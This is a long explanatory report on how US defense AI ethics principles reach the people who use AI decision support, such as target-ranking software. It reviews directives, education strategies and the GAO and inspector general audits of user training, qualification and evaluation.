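# What Official Audits Show About Defense AI Principles and the Training of Users

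## The principles, and what it would mean for them to reach a user

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, predict equipment failures, plan supplies and find targets. Much of this software is AI decision support, which gives a person an assessment, ranking, warning or recommended action and leaves the decision to them. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from AI that controls something physical, such as a missile in the last seconds of flight or a swarm of drones.

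Defense ministries have promised that people will exercise judgment when they act on the output of AI systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that official US strategies keep responsibility for decisions with military leaders and authorized personnel. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026).

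Government auditors, inspectors general and parliamentary committees have since examined how ministries govern AI and prepare people to use it. A user is the operator, analyst, staff officer or commander who acts on the software's output. The reports bear on whether users must learn anything, earn a qualification or pass a test before they act on it.

### A staff officer and a ranked list

A staff officer in a targeting cell might receive a ranked list of possible targets that software has found in satellite and drone imagery. The officer must decide which ones to pass to the commander.

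The nearest real counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, computer-vision models label objects in live video and draw a yellow box around each. Analysts review and validate the labels. A user can then select a detected target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that might strike it. The user can compare these options by time, distance and fuel.

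Public accounts differ on what the software ranks. CSIS describes a ranking of strike assets, which comes after someone has chosen the target. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. In Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*, an officer reviews the recommendations and either authorises a strike or forwards the package for approval. This section imagines an officer with the harder job of reviewing a ranked list of targets.

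According to CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall an Army demonstration in which a team of 20 matched work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Maven's use also extends well beyond a small group of specialists. CSIS estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

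Judgment at that desk consists partly of knowing where the software fails and partly of knowing one's own tendencies. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to spot flooded buildings from images of Houston and may do badly on Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. An officer who does not know where the training images came from has no particular reason to doubt the top of the list. Probasco and colleagues also warn of automation bias, in which untrained users defer to a machine even against their own judgment.

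The officer would also need to know how old the underlying records are. On 28 February 2026, a US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school, and that the site was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The association calls AI's role unclear, and officials told The New York Times that human error was the likelier cause, but in either case someone needed to question the target list entry.

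### The five principles

On 21 February 2020, Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for AI, which contain the US Department of Defense's central statement on judgment. The press release that followed, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the wording. Under the first principle, Responsible, the department's personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" while "remaining responsible for the development ...".

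The second principle, Equitable, commits the department to deliberate steps against unintended bias. Traceable requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers made it and how it operates, with methods and data sources open to audit. Reliable requires systems to have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department to test their safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as they are in service. Under Governable, the department should design systems to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and there must be a way to disengage or deactivate systems that don't behave as intended.

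Responsible and Traceable are the principles most relevant to the staff officer, and both changed before adoption. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, drafted the principles in October 2019. In its *AI Principles*, the board wrote that "human beings should" exercise judgment and remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as their use. The adopted text changed "should" to "will", added "care" and dropped "outcomes". The draft of Traceable called for understanding only among "technical experts". The adopted version 'relevant personnel' is broader and could include an officer who has never written code, though the principle doesn't define who is relevant. The adopted text also doesn't specify what level of judgment is appropriate for a given job, or how to tell whether someone has exercised it.

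The principles cover more than the department's directive on autonomy in weapons, which, as the board pointed out, does not address AI outside weapon systems. A memorandum from the deputy secretary (Department of Defense, 2021) reaffirmed them for all the department's AI "of any scale", in both warfighting and business uses. The principles therefore cover software that only ranks targets.

In January 2026 the secretary issued a new AI strategy under the name "Department of War." An executive order of September 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), lets officials use that name as a secondary title, but "Department of Defense" remains the controlling name in statute. In July 2026 the House passed a defense bill that would write the new name into law, according to AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming as part of an annual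 defense bill* (2026). In late October the title still rested on the executive order, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law* (2026).

The strategy, Department of War (2026), has a passage on "Responsible AI", the department's name since 2021 for putting the principles into practice. The passage is about models that have no ideological tuning and no vendor limits on lawful military use. The memorandum never mentions the five principles, and it orders the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with its directives. The principles have survived, at least on paper. In its October 2026 *Artificial Intelligence*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, still described Responsible AI as the approach that implements them.

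### From principle to record

A principle could reach the staff officer in seven steps, and each would leave something for an auditor to inspect.

| Step | What it would mean for the staff officer | What an auditor would ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Binding policy | A rule obliges people who act on ranked target lists to prepare for the task | The signed directive or instruction, its scope, and any waivers |
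| A plan with an owner | One office must carry out the rule by a set date | The implementation plan, the assignment of responsibility, milestones and funding |
| A named group of people | The officer's post falls under the rule | The definition of the group, and personnel data that mark each post in it |
| A course | Instruction exists on this software and its failures | The order that makes the course compulsory, and the syllabus |
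| A qualification standard | The officer knows what to demonstrate before working the list | The written standard, the pass mark, and the names of those who may sign |
| A test | Someone measures how the officer performs, alone or with the software | The test plan, the scored results and the test report |
| A record | The officer's file shows what happened and when | Training and qualification records, matched against the list of active accounts |

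A principle won't reach users if any step along the way fails. The Defense Innovation Board saw this risk at the first step, and its opening recommendation was for formal policy issuances "to ensure the lasting nature" of the principles. Whether a rule is set by policy or by law has since come to matter more. The January 2026 strategy counts obstacles in testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to clear away, and it sets up a monthly board with authority to waive requirements that no statute imposes. That board can waive a training rule that exists only in departmental policy, but not one that Congress has written into law.

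In the 2021 memorandum, the deputy secretary made the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's AI office, responsible for coordinating the work. The deputy secretary also set up a working council and gave it 90 days to produce an initial version of the plan known as the Pathway and 150 days to produce the final one. The memorandum covers education and training for the workforce in general terms. It set a training deadline only for the council's members, officers of colonel's rank and their civilian equivalents, who had to complete their training within 30 days of being appointed.

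The hardest step may be identifying users like the staff officer as a group. A department can readily list its computer scientists, but people who use AI for an hour a day while doing another job have no obvious code in a personnel database, and without one nobody can count how many have taken a course. GAO found this problem even with specialists. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* quotes GAO's finding that the department had not assigned responsibility for coding AI work roles in its data systems, developing a qualification program or updating workforce guidance.

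### Training, qualification and evaluation

Officials and their critics often use "training" for all three, which hides a good deal.

A training requirement is a binding rule that named people complete specified instruction. The staff officer satisfies it by attending the course. A qualification requirement is a binding rule that a person show a set standard of competence before doing a job. The officer might have to review fifty machine detections and catch enough of the false ones before the commander grants access to the live list. An evaluation requirement is a binding rule that someone test the performance of the user, or of the user and system together. Testers might give the whole cell and its software cases with known answers, under realistic time pressure, and count how many wrong targets get through.

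Meeting one of these requirements is little evidence that the others are met. An officer can finish a course and remember none of it. An officer who qualified last year on an older model may not know how the new one fails, and the 2026 strategy calls for putting the latest models in service within 30 days of public release. Testing the software alone would serve the Reliable principle, whose wording concerns AI capabilities, but it would not show a commander whether the officer can spot the software's mistakes.

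Probasco and colleagues treat the three separately in their advice to commanders. They want operators to learn in the classroom and through experience, with tailored examinations and an official qualification for those whose systems support lethal decisions. They also want frequent or continuous certification of the whole unit, and routine logs of how people use the system and how well it works. A later version of the work, CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making*, repeats the distinction. Such schemes are feasible, because the 2024 paper names a program at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as an early leader in qualifying and certifying users, though it bases this on personal correspondence. The recommendations come from researchers and are not binding.

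### How the reviewers work

An auditor compares what exists with a criterion, a statement of what ought to exist. The criterion may come from a law, a regulation, government-wide guidance or the agency's own plan. Where the two differ, the auditor looks for the cause and recommends a remedy. In GAO's audit of the department's AI workforce, the criterion was federal regulation and guidance under which, in GAO's summary, an agency's operating plan for its workforce should support its strategic plan. The department's operating plan did not consistently cover the AI actions in the strategic plan, and the auditors judged that an update would better guide the services' planning.

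GAO usually begins an audit because Congress has requested or ordered it. For example, a Senate report accompanying a defense bill called for the October 2026 review of Responsible AI. The auditors read documents, question officials and visit sites. GAO (2026) says in its AI strategy that AI cannot replace the first-hand evidence from site visits.

GAO then tracks each recommendation until it accepts that the agency has acted. It may close a recommendation once the agency issues a document, if that is all the recommendation called for. For example, GAO closed one recommendation about the department's AI strategy as implemented after officials issued a new strategy in 2023. That closure does not show whether any user took a course.

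The need for a criterion also explains why auditors rarely fault the absence of something that no rule requires. GAO (2026) published an audit of AI purchasing in April. HSToday reported that officials at four agencies, including the Department of Defense, told GAO they were not prepared to share lessons from AI purchases because their own policies did not require them to collect any. GAO could still find fault by using a criterion from outside the department, the White House budget office's statement that agencies should share such knowledge.

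If no law, directive or plan requires the staff officer to qualify, an auditor who finds no qualification records has found no violation, and the report may never mention the officer. When an audit doesn't mention training, the training may be excellent, or nobody may have been required to provide it, so the omission is weak evidence either way. GAO can hold agencies to the practices in its own AI accountability framework, but a department can dismiss an auditor's idea of good practice more easily than a breach of its own orders.

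An inspector general's office is part of the department but legally independent of its management. It conducts evaluations as well as audits, often of a single program or command, which can bring it closer to an individual officer's work than a department-wide audit would. Its position inside the department is also awkward in two ways. Under the Inspector General Act, the secretary of defense may stop a review that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but must then give Congress the reasons. The 2021 memorandum also gave the inspector general a seat on the council that was to write the Pathway, making a future evaluator of the plan one of its drafters.

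Ministers, officers, companies and academics give evidence to a parliamentary committee in writing or by answering questions in public. It then publishes its conclusions, and the government replies. The committee does not need a criterion to judge against, so it can call for a qualification that no rule yet requires. Its evidence is mostly testimony, however. If a minister says that officers receive training on AI, the members learn the ministry's position, but they would still need the training records to find out which officers were trained, on which system, and to what standard.

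## What US rules and plans ask of people who use AI

The strictest US rule on preparing people to use military AI applies to weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version and applies to every organization in the department. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further operator action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. The department must design both so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

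### Operators of weapons

The heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies must "certify that operators have been trained in system capabilities, doctrine, and TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures), so that operators can exercise judgment and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. They must also establish training and review it periodically, so that operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" under realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do to the system. The combatant commanders, who run operations, must then use each weapon in keeping with that training and certification.

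The directive ties training to design by requiring that a weapon's interface be readily understandable to *trained* operators. The interface must also give clear feedback on the system's status and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface could meet this standard and still confuse someone without the training. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* presents the training and interface rules together, as ways to help a person determine that a weapon will be used with appropriate care.

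The certification is a training requirement, as defined earlier, because an official attests that operators received instruction. The directive doesn't require operators to reach a score, perform a task or recertify by a set date, though a service could add all of these requirements.

For some autonomous weapons, the directive comes closer to requiring an evaluation. Before such a weapon enters service, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that its interface, doctrine and training have been shown to let people exercise judgment. That could mean a scored trial of crew and weapon together, but the directive doesn't specify one. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are several kinds of autonomous weapon, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review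 in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the separate duty to train and certify operators.

Whether any of this applies to the staff officer with the ranked list of targets depends on the directive's definitions. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which rules out software that forecasts engine failures or plans supplies. Targeting software is harder to classify. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators or prioritize targets already selected. Software with those functions is plainly covered inside a missile battery. In a headquarters, where it might feed a dozen different weapons, coverage depends on what counts as a "weapon system", a term the directive leaves to the department's general dictionary. Even if the software qualified, the officer might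 not, because an "operator" is a person who operates a platform or weapon system, and that does not clearly describe someone reviewing a list.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. It proposes a new definition, which suggests that the current one doesn't clearly cover this software. If the department adopted the new definition, the services would have a much stronger reason to certify the people who work with the software.

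On 5 June 2026 the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which favored tightening the existing definitions over replacing them, still described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

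### The 2020 education strategy

Outside weapons, the department has relied mostly on plans. The oldest began with section 256 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, in which Congress ordered the secretary to write a strategy for educating service members "in relevant occupational fields" about AI. The strategy had to include a curriculum to give them a basic knowledge of AI. Its required topics included software coding, AI design, and the technology's biases, weaknesses and ethical issues. The law gave the secretary 270 days to send Congress the strategy and a plan for carrying it out, but it did not require any service member to take a course.

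The Department of Defense's *DoD AI Education Strategy*, delivered in September 2020, went further than Congress had asked. It covered civilians and reservists as well as active-duty troops, in every career field, and sorted them into six "archetypes" by how they deal with AI. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would run the learning programs for four archetypes, and the department's components (its services, agencies and commands) would run those for the other two.

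| Archetype | Who belongs to it | Who would run the program |
|---|---|---|
| Lead AI | Senior executives and general officers who set policy and direction | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
| Drive AI | Managers of acquisition, requirements, technology and products | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
| Create AI | Researchers, engineers, data scientists and testers | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
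| Facilitate AI | Product owners and interface designers who relay users' needs to developers | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
| Embed AI | Technicians who work beside users and keep the tools running | Components |
| Employ AI | End users in operations, intelligence, logistics, health and support | Components |

The staff officer belongs in the Employ AI group, along with most of the department's workforce. By the strategy's rough estimate, the group includes more than 100,000 military personnel and more than 100,000 civilians. They would learn basic AI concepts, how to use the tools made for them, how to "identify questionable outputs" and how to ask for new tools. By the end of the program, they should be able to interpret an application's output and use it to inform a decision.

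This describes quite well what an officer needs in order to exercise judgment, but it has little force as a rule. The strategy presents its learning plans as guidance that components can adapt, not as "a prescriptive implementation plan". The archetypes have a similar status. Components were to identify which individuals fit each archetype, but planners did not intend the archetypes to replace military occupational specialties or to enter civilian personnel systems. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center still had to find or build a way to track people across the department's separate databases.

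End users were also late in the strategy's order of spending. Its priority was to deliver AI capabilities quickly and at scale, so the first money went to senior leaders, who could change policy and create demand, and to the product teams that would build the tools. The first pilot, planned for October 2020, put 84 acquisition and requirements staff through an intensive program on AI technology and how to specify and buy it. Other pilots would follow in fiscal 2021, and larger programs from fiscal 2022.

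The strategy proposed to delay training for some groups "until absolutely necessary", partly because the department would have to pay to train a very large workforce. Few AI tools had also reached the field in 2020, and someone who learned to question a program that year but first saw it in 2024 would have forgotten most of the lesson. End users would instead receive instruction on the strengths and limitations of each application as it arrived. This is sensible as long as somebody makes sure that the instruction arrives with the software. Otherwise, the people who most need to recognize a bad output will not have been trained.

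The strategy's measures of success would not have revealed such a failure quickly. The department planned to track the number of AI applications delivered, people enrolled and people who finished, the cost of each, and whether participants and components were satisfied. Assessment scores from before and after the program would show whether people had learned the material. None of the measures covered whether graduates made better decisions with the software once they were back at work.

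### The Pathway

The June 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway was meant to turn the five ethical principles into tasks for specific offices. Two of its six tenets directly concern users.

Under the tenet on warfighter trust, the department would provide education and training. It would also build a testing framework with real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and user feedback. The goal was for system operators to become familiar and proficient enough with the technology to have "justified confidence" in it. The aim of the workforce tenet was to give everyone in the AI workforce an understanding of the technology suited to their duties under the 2020 archetypes. In principle, this included Employ AI users.

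Confidence is justified when it matches how well the software performs, so an officer who has it will know when to distrust the list. According to GAO's summary, the Pathway also intends Responsible AI to foster trust in order to overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption. A course can serve both purposes, but they diverge when the software is unreliable. Teaching officers to reject more of its recommendations might greatly improve their judgment without speeding up adoption.

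The Pathway assigns its 64 lines of effort to offices and components. An officer who never attends a course breaches none of them, although the officer's component may have fallen behind on its own tasks. In a survey covered later, GAO asked ten components about their progress. The Pathway has more force for weapons because Directive 3000.09 requires the AI in them to be consistent with it. The directive doesn't require this of software outside weapons.

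### The case for leaving the content to components

The 2020 strategy and the Pathway divide the work in much the same way. A central office supplies guidance and shared material, while components decide what their own people need to learn and find the money and staff to teach it. Officials in the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), which replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022, described this to GAO as a federated approach.

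The best reason for having each component train its own users is that they do different work. A mechanic who reads a forecast of engine failures needs to know when the sensor data are stale, while a targeting officer needs to know which landscapes and buildings cause errors in the image model. A single course for both would have to be too general to help either of them much. A component also knows when a new tool will arrive and who will use it, which a central office may not, and it can add the lesson to courses its people already take. Under the Department of Defense strategy, components would still draw on shared modules, such as an introductory AI course and one on responsible use. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would measure each component's program for end users and look for gaps.

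Checking programs, the last of these tasks, is the weak point. The strategy acknowledges that the department had no consistent way to coordinate, assess or track AI skills, so the center would have lacked the records it needed. Responsibility for training can also be unclear when organizations share software. Suppose an Army officer joins a headquarters that serves several branches and starts using a targeting system that another organization bought. The Army, the headquarters and the buyer could each reasonably believe that one of the others had arranged the training.

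The central office, the CDAO, currently leaves most of the questions to components. Its *Workforce Training* page asks organizations what AI skills their teams need and how they measure whether training works. It then links to the 2020 strategy, an Air Force learning platform and material from MIT. These are good questions, but no rule requires components to be able to answer them.

### New orders in 2025 and 2026

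A general drive to cut compulsory courses has made it harder to add a new one. The Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025), a memorandum of 30 September, removed Privacy Act training from the list of courses common to all the services and told officials to consolidate other topics. The department also planned to drop the fixed schedule for refresher training on human trafficking, but only after Congress passed the necessary legislation. If a statute required a course on AI, the department would likewise need Congress to act before relaxing that requirement.

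The Department of War issued its January 2026 AI strategy on the same day as two other memoranda. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, describes the three as a wartime-speed program for AI and data. The strategy is addressed to senior Pentagon leaders, combatant commanders and agency directors, so its orders primarily bind them. According to GAO, the strategy set new timelines for AI development, called for metrics of how each new capability affects the mission, and made a model's objectivity a main criterion for buying it.

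The strategy's passage on Responsible AI changes what the term covers. In the Pathway, the term included what operators knew and how testers used their feedback. In the strategy, it concerns whether a model is free from ideological tuning and vendor limits. A model could fully satisfy that passage even if the officer using it had never heard of automation bias. The mission metrics might catch some of the resulting mistakes if their designers count wrong targets as well as time saved. As of January, GAO still listed training among the services that the CDAO provides to support components, so the strategy did not abolish that role, but it also set no new standard for users to meet.

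The president's June memorandum is more relevant to staff officers than Directive 3000.09 because it isn't confined to weapons. It orders the secretary and the director of national intelligence to develop and carry out an "AI for National Security Curriculum" within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. They must ensure that "relevant personnel" are trained to use AI systems in accordance with the applicable guidance and keep up with what current AI can and cannot do. The order is about using AI, while much of the earlier effort was about building and buying it.

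Like the Traceable principle, the order leaves "relevant personnel" undefined, and it mentions no examination. Two officials are responsible for the curriculum, subject to funding, and it is unclear whether they have issued it. It may not have been a high priority, since the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) omits it from a list of the memorandum's main orders, which includes the new autonomy directive and a reserve of outside AI experts.

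### What Congress has required

Congress has legislated repeatedly on the department's AI workforce, mostly on specialists. In its June 2026 review, the Congressional Research Service highlights two sections of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022. Section 226 required the department to assess gaps in AI skills among its military and civilian personnel and to set metrics for recruiting, training and managing talent. Section 909 made officials responsible for defining AI workforce roles and developing qualification and training programs for them. Both sections could have led to a standard for users if the department had counted users as part of the AI workforce. A later audit, discussed in its own section, examined whom the department counted.

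According to the same review, the Congress that passed the fiscal 2026 defense act has enacted further provisions on AI oversight and the AI-enabled workforce. The review mentions none that requires users to complete training before acting on an AI system's output.

Senators have proposed writing the human-judgment principle into law through the fiscal 2027 defense bill. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, describes the Senate's version, which had not yet reached the floor. The bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also put some of the testing rules in Directive 3000.09 into statute.

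The ban on planning attacks without human judgment would cover more than the directive does, because it would apply to how people use AI, whether or not the software is part of a weapon. That could put the staff officer's ranked list under a legal rule for the first time. But the bill, like the Responsible principle, doesn't say what judgment would involve, so it's unclear whether an officer who approved forty targets in an hour without knowing how the software ranked them would comply.

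### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the department gave nearly all its personnel access to AI at once through GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial chatbots that is approved for sensitive but unclassified information. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced on 9 December that it was immediately available for tasks such as writing documents and doing research (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). By June 2026, more than 1.6 million of the department's personnel had used it, according to a Department of War announcement.

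The platform is a test of the argument for leaving training to components, because a central authority fielded it to the whole workforce on a single day and no component could train its people beforehand. In its launch announcement, the Department of War offered all employees free training meant to build their confidence and help them realize the platform's potential. That fits the 2020 idea of training people as the software arrives, but the training was not required for access.

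Some of the people who received it wanted more. A reservist told DefenseScoop that he was surprised by how little information came from the top, and that users should know their queries might not be accurate or private. A senior enlisted leader decided not to use the platform for the time being. Even people who had used chatbots for military work thought the Pentagon should set up a training program, as it does for most of its equipment. These few reactions, gathered around the launch, can't show how well the average user understood the tool.

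The Marine Corps' order on the platform, *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*, warns that generative AI may produce inaccurate, biased or incomplete information. It requires all personnel to critically evaluate and verify AI output before using it for official purposes, and it holds the user accountable for any resulting product. This applies the Responsible principle to individual users. Verifying output takes some skill, since a Marine who doesn't know that a chatbot can invent a regulation has no reason to look the regulation up. The companion guidance, the Marine Corps' *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, points to self-help resources for learning.

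A compulsory course followed in May 2026. *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (Marine Corps Times, 2026) reported that every Marine, active or reserve, officer or enlisted, must complete a basic AI course by 31 December 2026. Civilian employees are "highly encouraged" to take it. This is a true training requirement because it specifies the people, the course and the deadline, and an auditor could check completions against the personnel rolls.

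The 45-minute online course consists of interview-style segments in which experts discuss policy, practical uses and responsible use, including how AI can support decisions. A spokesman for the Marines' training command said the course is meant to build awareness of the tool rather than technical expertise. Intermediate and advanced courses are in development. The Marine Corps' AI lead told MeriTalk that wider adoption of the platform would depend less on technology than on training, leadership and helping people see how the tools improve their daily work.

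A 45-minute course may be a reasonable start for a Marine who uses a chatbot to draft memos. It would help a Marine who reviews targets much less, because a general introduction can't cover how a particular image model fails. A Marine could also use GenAI.mil for more than a year before completing the required training, if they started in the tool's first week and took the course in the last week of 2026.

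## Audits of strategy, policy and purchasing

GAO and the Department of Defense's inspector general published five reviews of the department's AI strategies, policy and purchasing between 2020 and 2026. The reviewers worked mainly from documents and interviews with officials. Such evidence can show whether a signed policy exists and whether an office is responsible for carrying it out, which are the first two steps between a principle and the staff officer. It shows much less about how the officer handles a ranked list.

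### Governance in 2020

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data and Technology* (2020) was originally meant to find gaps in how the department governed its AI, protected it and secured ownership rights. When the auditors started, the department had no overall AI governance framework or standards to examine, and individual components were developing and coordinating their own projects. The auditors instead measured the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's progress toward a framework and checked whether components protected AI data from cyber threats.

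On governance, the auditors measured the center against the duties that Congress, the department's AI strategy and the deputy secretary had given it. As of March 2020, the center had hired staff and set objectives. The auditors also counted the adoption of the ethical principles weeks earlier as progress. They described all this as "some steps" in their summary and "few steps" in the heading of the full finding. The center still needed a standard definition of AI, a guide to classifying AI data, an accurate way to count AI projects, and legal and privacy standards. The auditors also found lapses in basic security at four components and two contractors, such as systems that did not consistently enforce strong passwords or lock when idle.

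The auditors made 34 recommendations. At publication they listed three as closed, eight as unresolved and 23 as resolved, meaning that officials had proposed adequate action but not finished it. The department's chief information officer, replying for the center, agreed to create a central repository of AI projects and review the portfolio regularly. The auditors could not tell from his comments what he would do about the definition or the classification guide. The Navy rejected the finding on physical security and did not respond to the recommendations. It is unclear how many of the 34 remain open.

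An auditor asking about operators in 2020 would have had few commitments to hold the department to, because the education strategy, with its learning plan for end users, came out three months after this audit.

### Nine strategies and an unsigned charter

By early 2022 the department had nine AI-related strategies and plans. In a review published that March, GAO examined whether these documents had the characteristics of a comprehensive strategy, whether the department had identified its AI activities, and whether its organizations followed leading practices for collaboration. The auditors read laws and strategies, interviewed officials and surveyed the department. They had issued a fuller version of the review in February, and the public version omits information the department considered sensitive.

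The plans did not fully describe the resources AI would need or the risks of adopting it. The department's inventory of AI activities left out classified ones, which probably include much of the software that helps find targets. Officials were still drafting guidance on which organizations were responsible for what.

The department agreed with all seven recommendations, and GAO has since closed six, mostly because the department issued new documents. One recommendation called for guidance that included performance indicators for AI. GAO closed it after the department promised in a strategy to establish indicators and issued guidance describing a process for developing them. Another called for a plan to bring users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for AI development. These users were people who needed development tools, not officers who act on an AI system's output. The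 department later dropped the platform, and GAO accepted that its replacements met the recommendation's intent.

The one recommendation still open concerns roles and responsibilities. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) encountered the same problem when it evaluated the CDAO from January 2023 to June 2024. The evaluators intended to assess how the CDAO made strategy and policy and how it bought and developed AI products.

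The auditors dropped the part on products after concluding that the policy problems needed action, and said they would consider a separate evaluation later. That part was more likely than the part on policy to bring them into contact with working software and its users. The officials they interviewed came from the CDAO and three other headquarters offices, which handled information technology, privacy and civil liberties, and administration.

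The evaluators took their criteria mainly from the deputy secretary's orders and the department's 2023 AI strategy. A memorandum of 1 February 2022 had set a deadline of 1 June 2022 for a chartering directive that would set out the CDAO's authority. In June 2024, two years after that deadline, the directive, its accompanying instruction and the plan for carrying out the 2023 strategy were all still unsigned drafts. Officials blamed the amount of coordination the directive needed across the department and a staff shortage in the office that handles policy publication.

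The delay had visible effects. The evaluators found more than 60 official documents still assigned to the four organizations that had merged into the CDAO, and the drafts would cancel or absorb only six of them. The CDAO and the chief information officer's staff disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and each worried that the other's responsibilities overlapped its own.

The evaluators also concluded that the department "may not be effectively implementing or achieving the full benefits of AI". They inferred this from the missing documents and gave no example of the unsigned charter causing a system to fail or a user to make a mistake. The CDAO's acting deputy for policy called the conclusion credible but disputed the cause. He wrote that his office already had guidance for carrying out the strategy, that this guidance did not need a formal signature, and that the evaluators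 should blame the department's "siloed structure" instead. The evaluators refused because they had no evidence that the structure was the cause.

He neither agreed nor disagreed with the two recommendations. The evaluators accepted the final version of his office's guidance and closed the recommendation for an implementation plan. They kept open the recommendation to review older guidance and approve the charter and instruction.

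A footnote in the evaluation concerns the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the CDAO developed under the Pathway so that project teams could check their work against the department's principles and good practice. The evaluation quotes the CDAO's description of the Toolkit as "a voluntary process" without comment. A team could therefore field targeting software without using the Toolkit, and an auditor could not fault the team for that alone.

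### The charter since 2024

The department published the charter a few days after the evaluation came out. David Edwards, an official in the inspector general's office, told Federal News Network that the accompanying instruction was still under review but "expected shortly". He said his office would close the last recommendation once the instruction was published.

In August 2025 the department reorganized the CDAO and directed the under secretary for research and engineering to update the charter. A year later, officials told GAO they were still coordinating the new charter and a "capstone" policy on what each component must do. They estimated they would finish by April 2027, almost five years after the original deadline.

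A charter would not itself train users, but an office with unsettled authority would find it hard to impose a training rule on the services, which can treat its guidance as advice. The missing policy on components' roles may matter more to the staff officer, because it could settle whether the officer's service, the headquarters or the software's buyer must arrange training.

The same problem can appear fixed in one auditor's tracker and unresolved in the other's, partly because the auditors worded their recommendations differently. GAO closed its recommendation on common AI terminology after the CDAO issued a lexicon in September 2023. The DoD Office of Inspector General said in 2024 that it would not close its remaining recommendation until the charter and instruction were published with key AI terms in them.

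On 29 June 2026, the inspector general's office opened a review to check which of its AI recommendations officials had carried out. Its notice, the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), uses the department's secondary name, the Department of War. The review covers open recommendations from five reports: the 2024 evaluation, two advisories on quantum technology, and two classified evaluations, one of language software in the intelligence agencies and one of Maven.

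The evaluators plan to work at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and three headquarters offices, including the office of the under secretary for personnel and readiness, which oversees training policy. The notice doesn't mention training or give a date for results, and it is unclear whether the evaluators have reported. Their objective is to check action on earlier recommendations, so they may have no reason to examine users unless a classified recommendation concerns users.

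### Guidance for buyers

The department can also prepare users through purchasing, because it can write a vendor's duties into a contract. GAO published a report on AI for weapon systems in February 2022 and, in 2023 and 2026, two broader reviews of how the department buys AI.

For its 2023 review, which ran from February 2022 to June 2023, GAO asked 13 private companies with AI expertise what they consider when they acquire AI, and sorted the answers into 31 factors. It then compared the department's buying guidance with these factors. GAO found that neither the department as a whole nor the military services had issued guidance specific to buying AI. The department planned to write some but had no timeline. Some offices had produced handbooks, but *Watchdog Says DoD Needs Department-Wide AI Acquisition Guidance*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes the audit's description of these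 as "informal and internal documents" that set no component-wide policy.

Representatives of one company told GAO that making users aware of automation bias may lead to better outcomes, because users might pause to consider whether they trust the machine more than their own judgment. Company representatives also said that AI might be unsuitable for problems that require moral decisions unless a person oversees it. These opinions are sensible, but the auditors did not test whether a warning about automation bias changes what users do.

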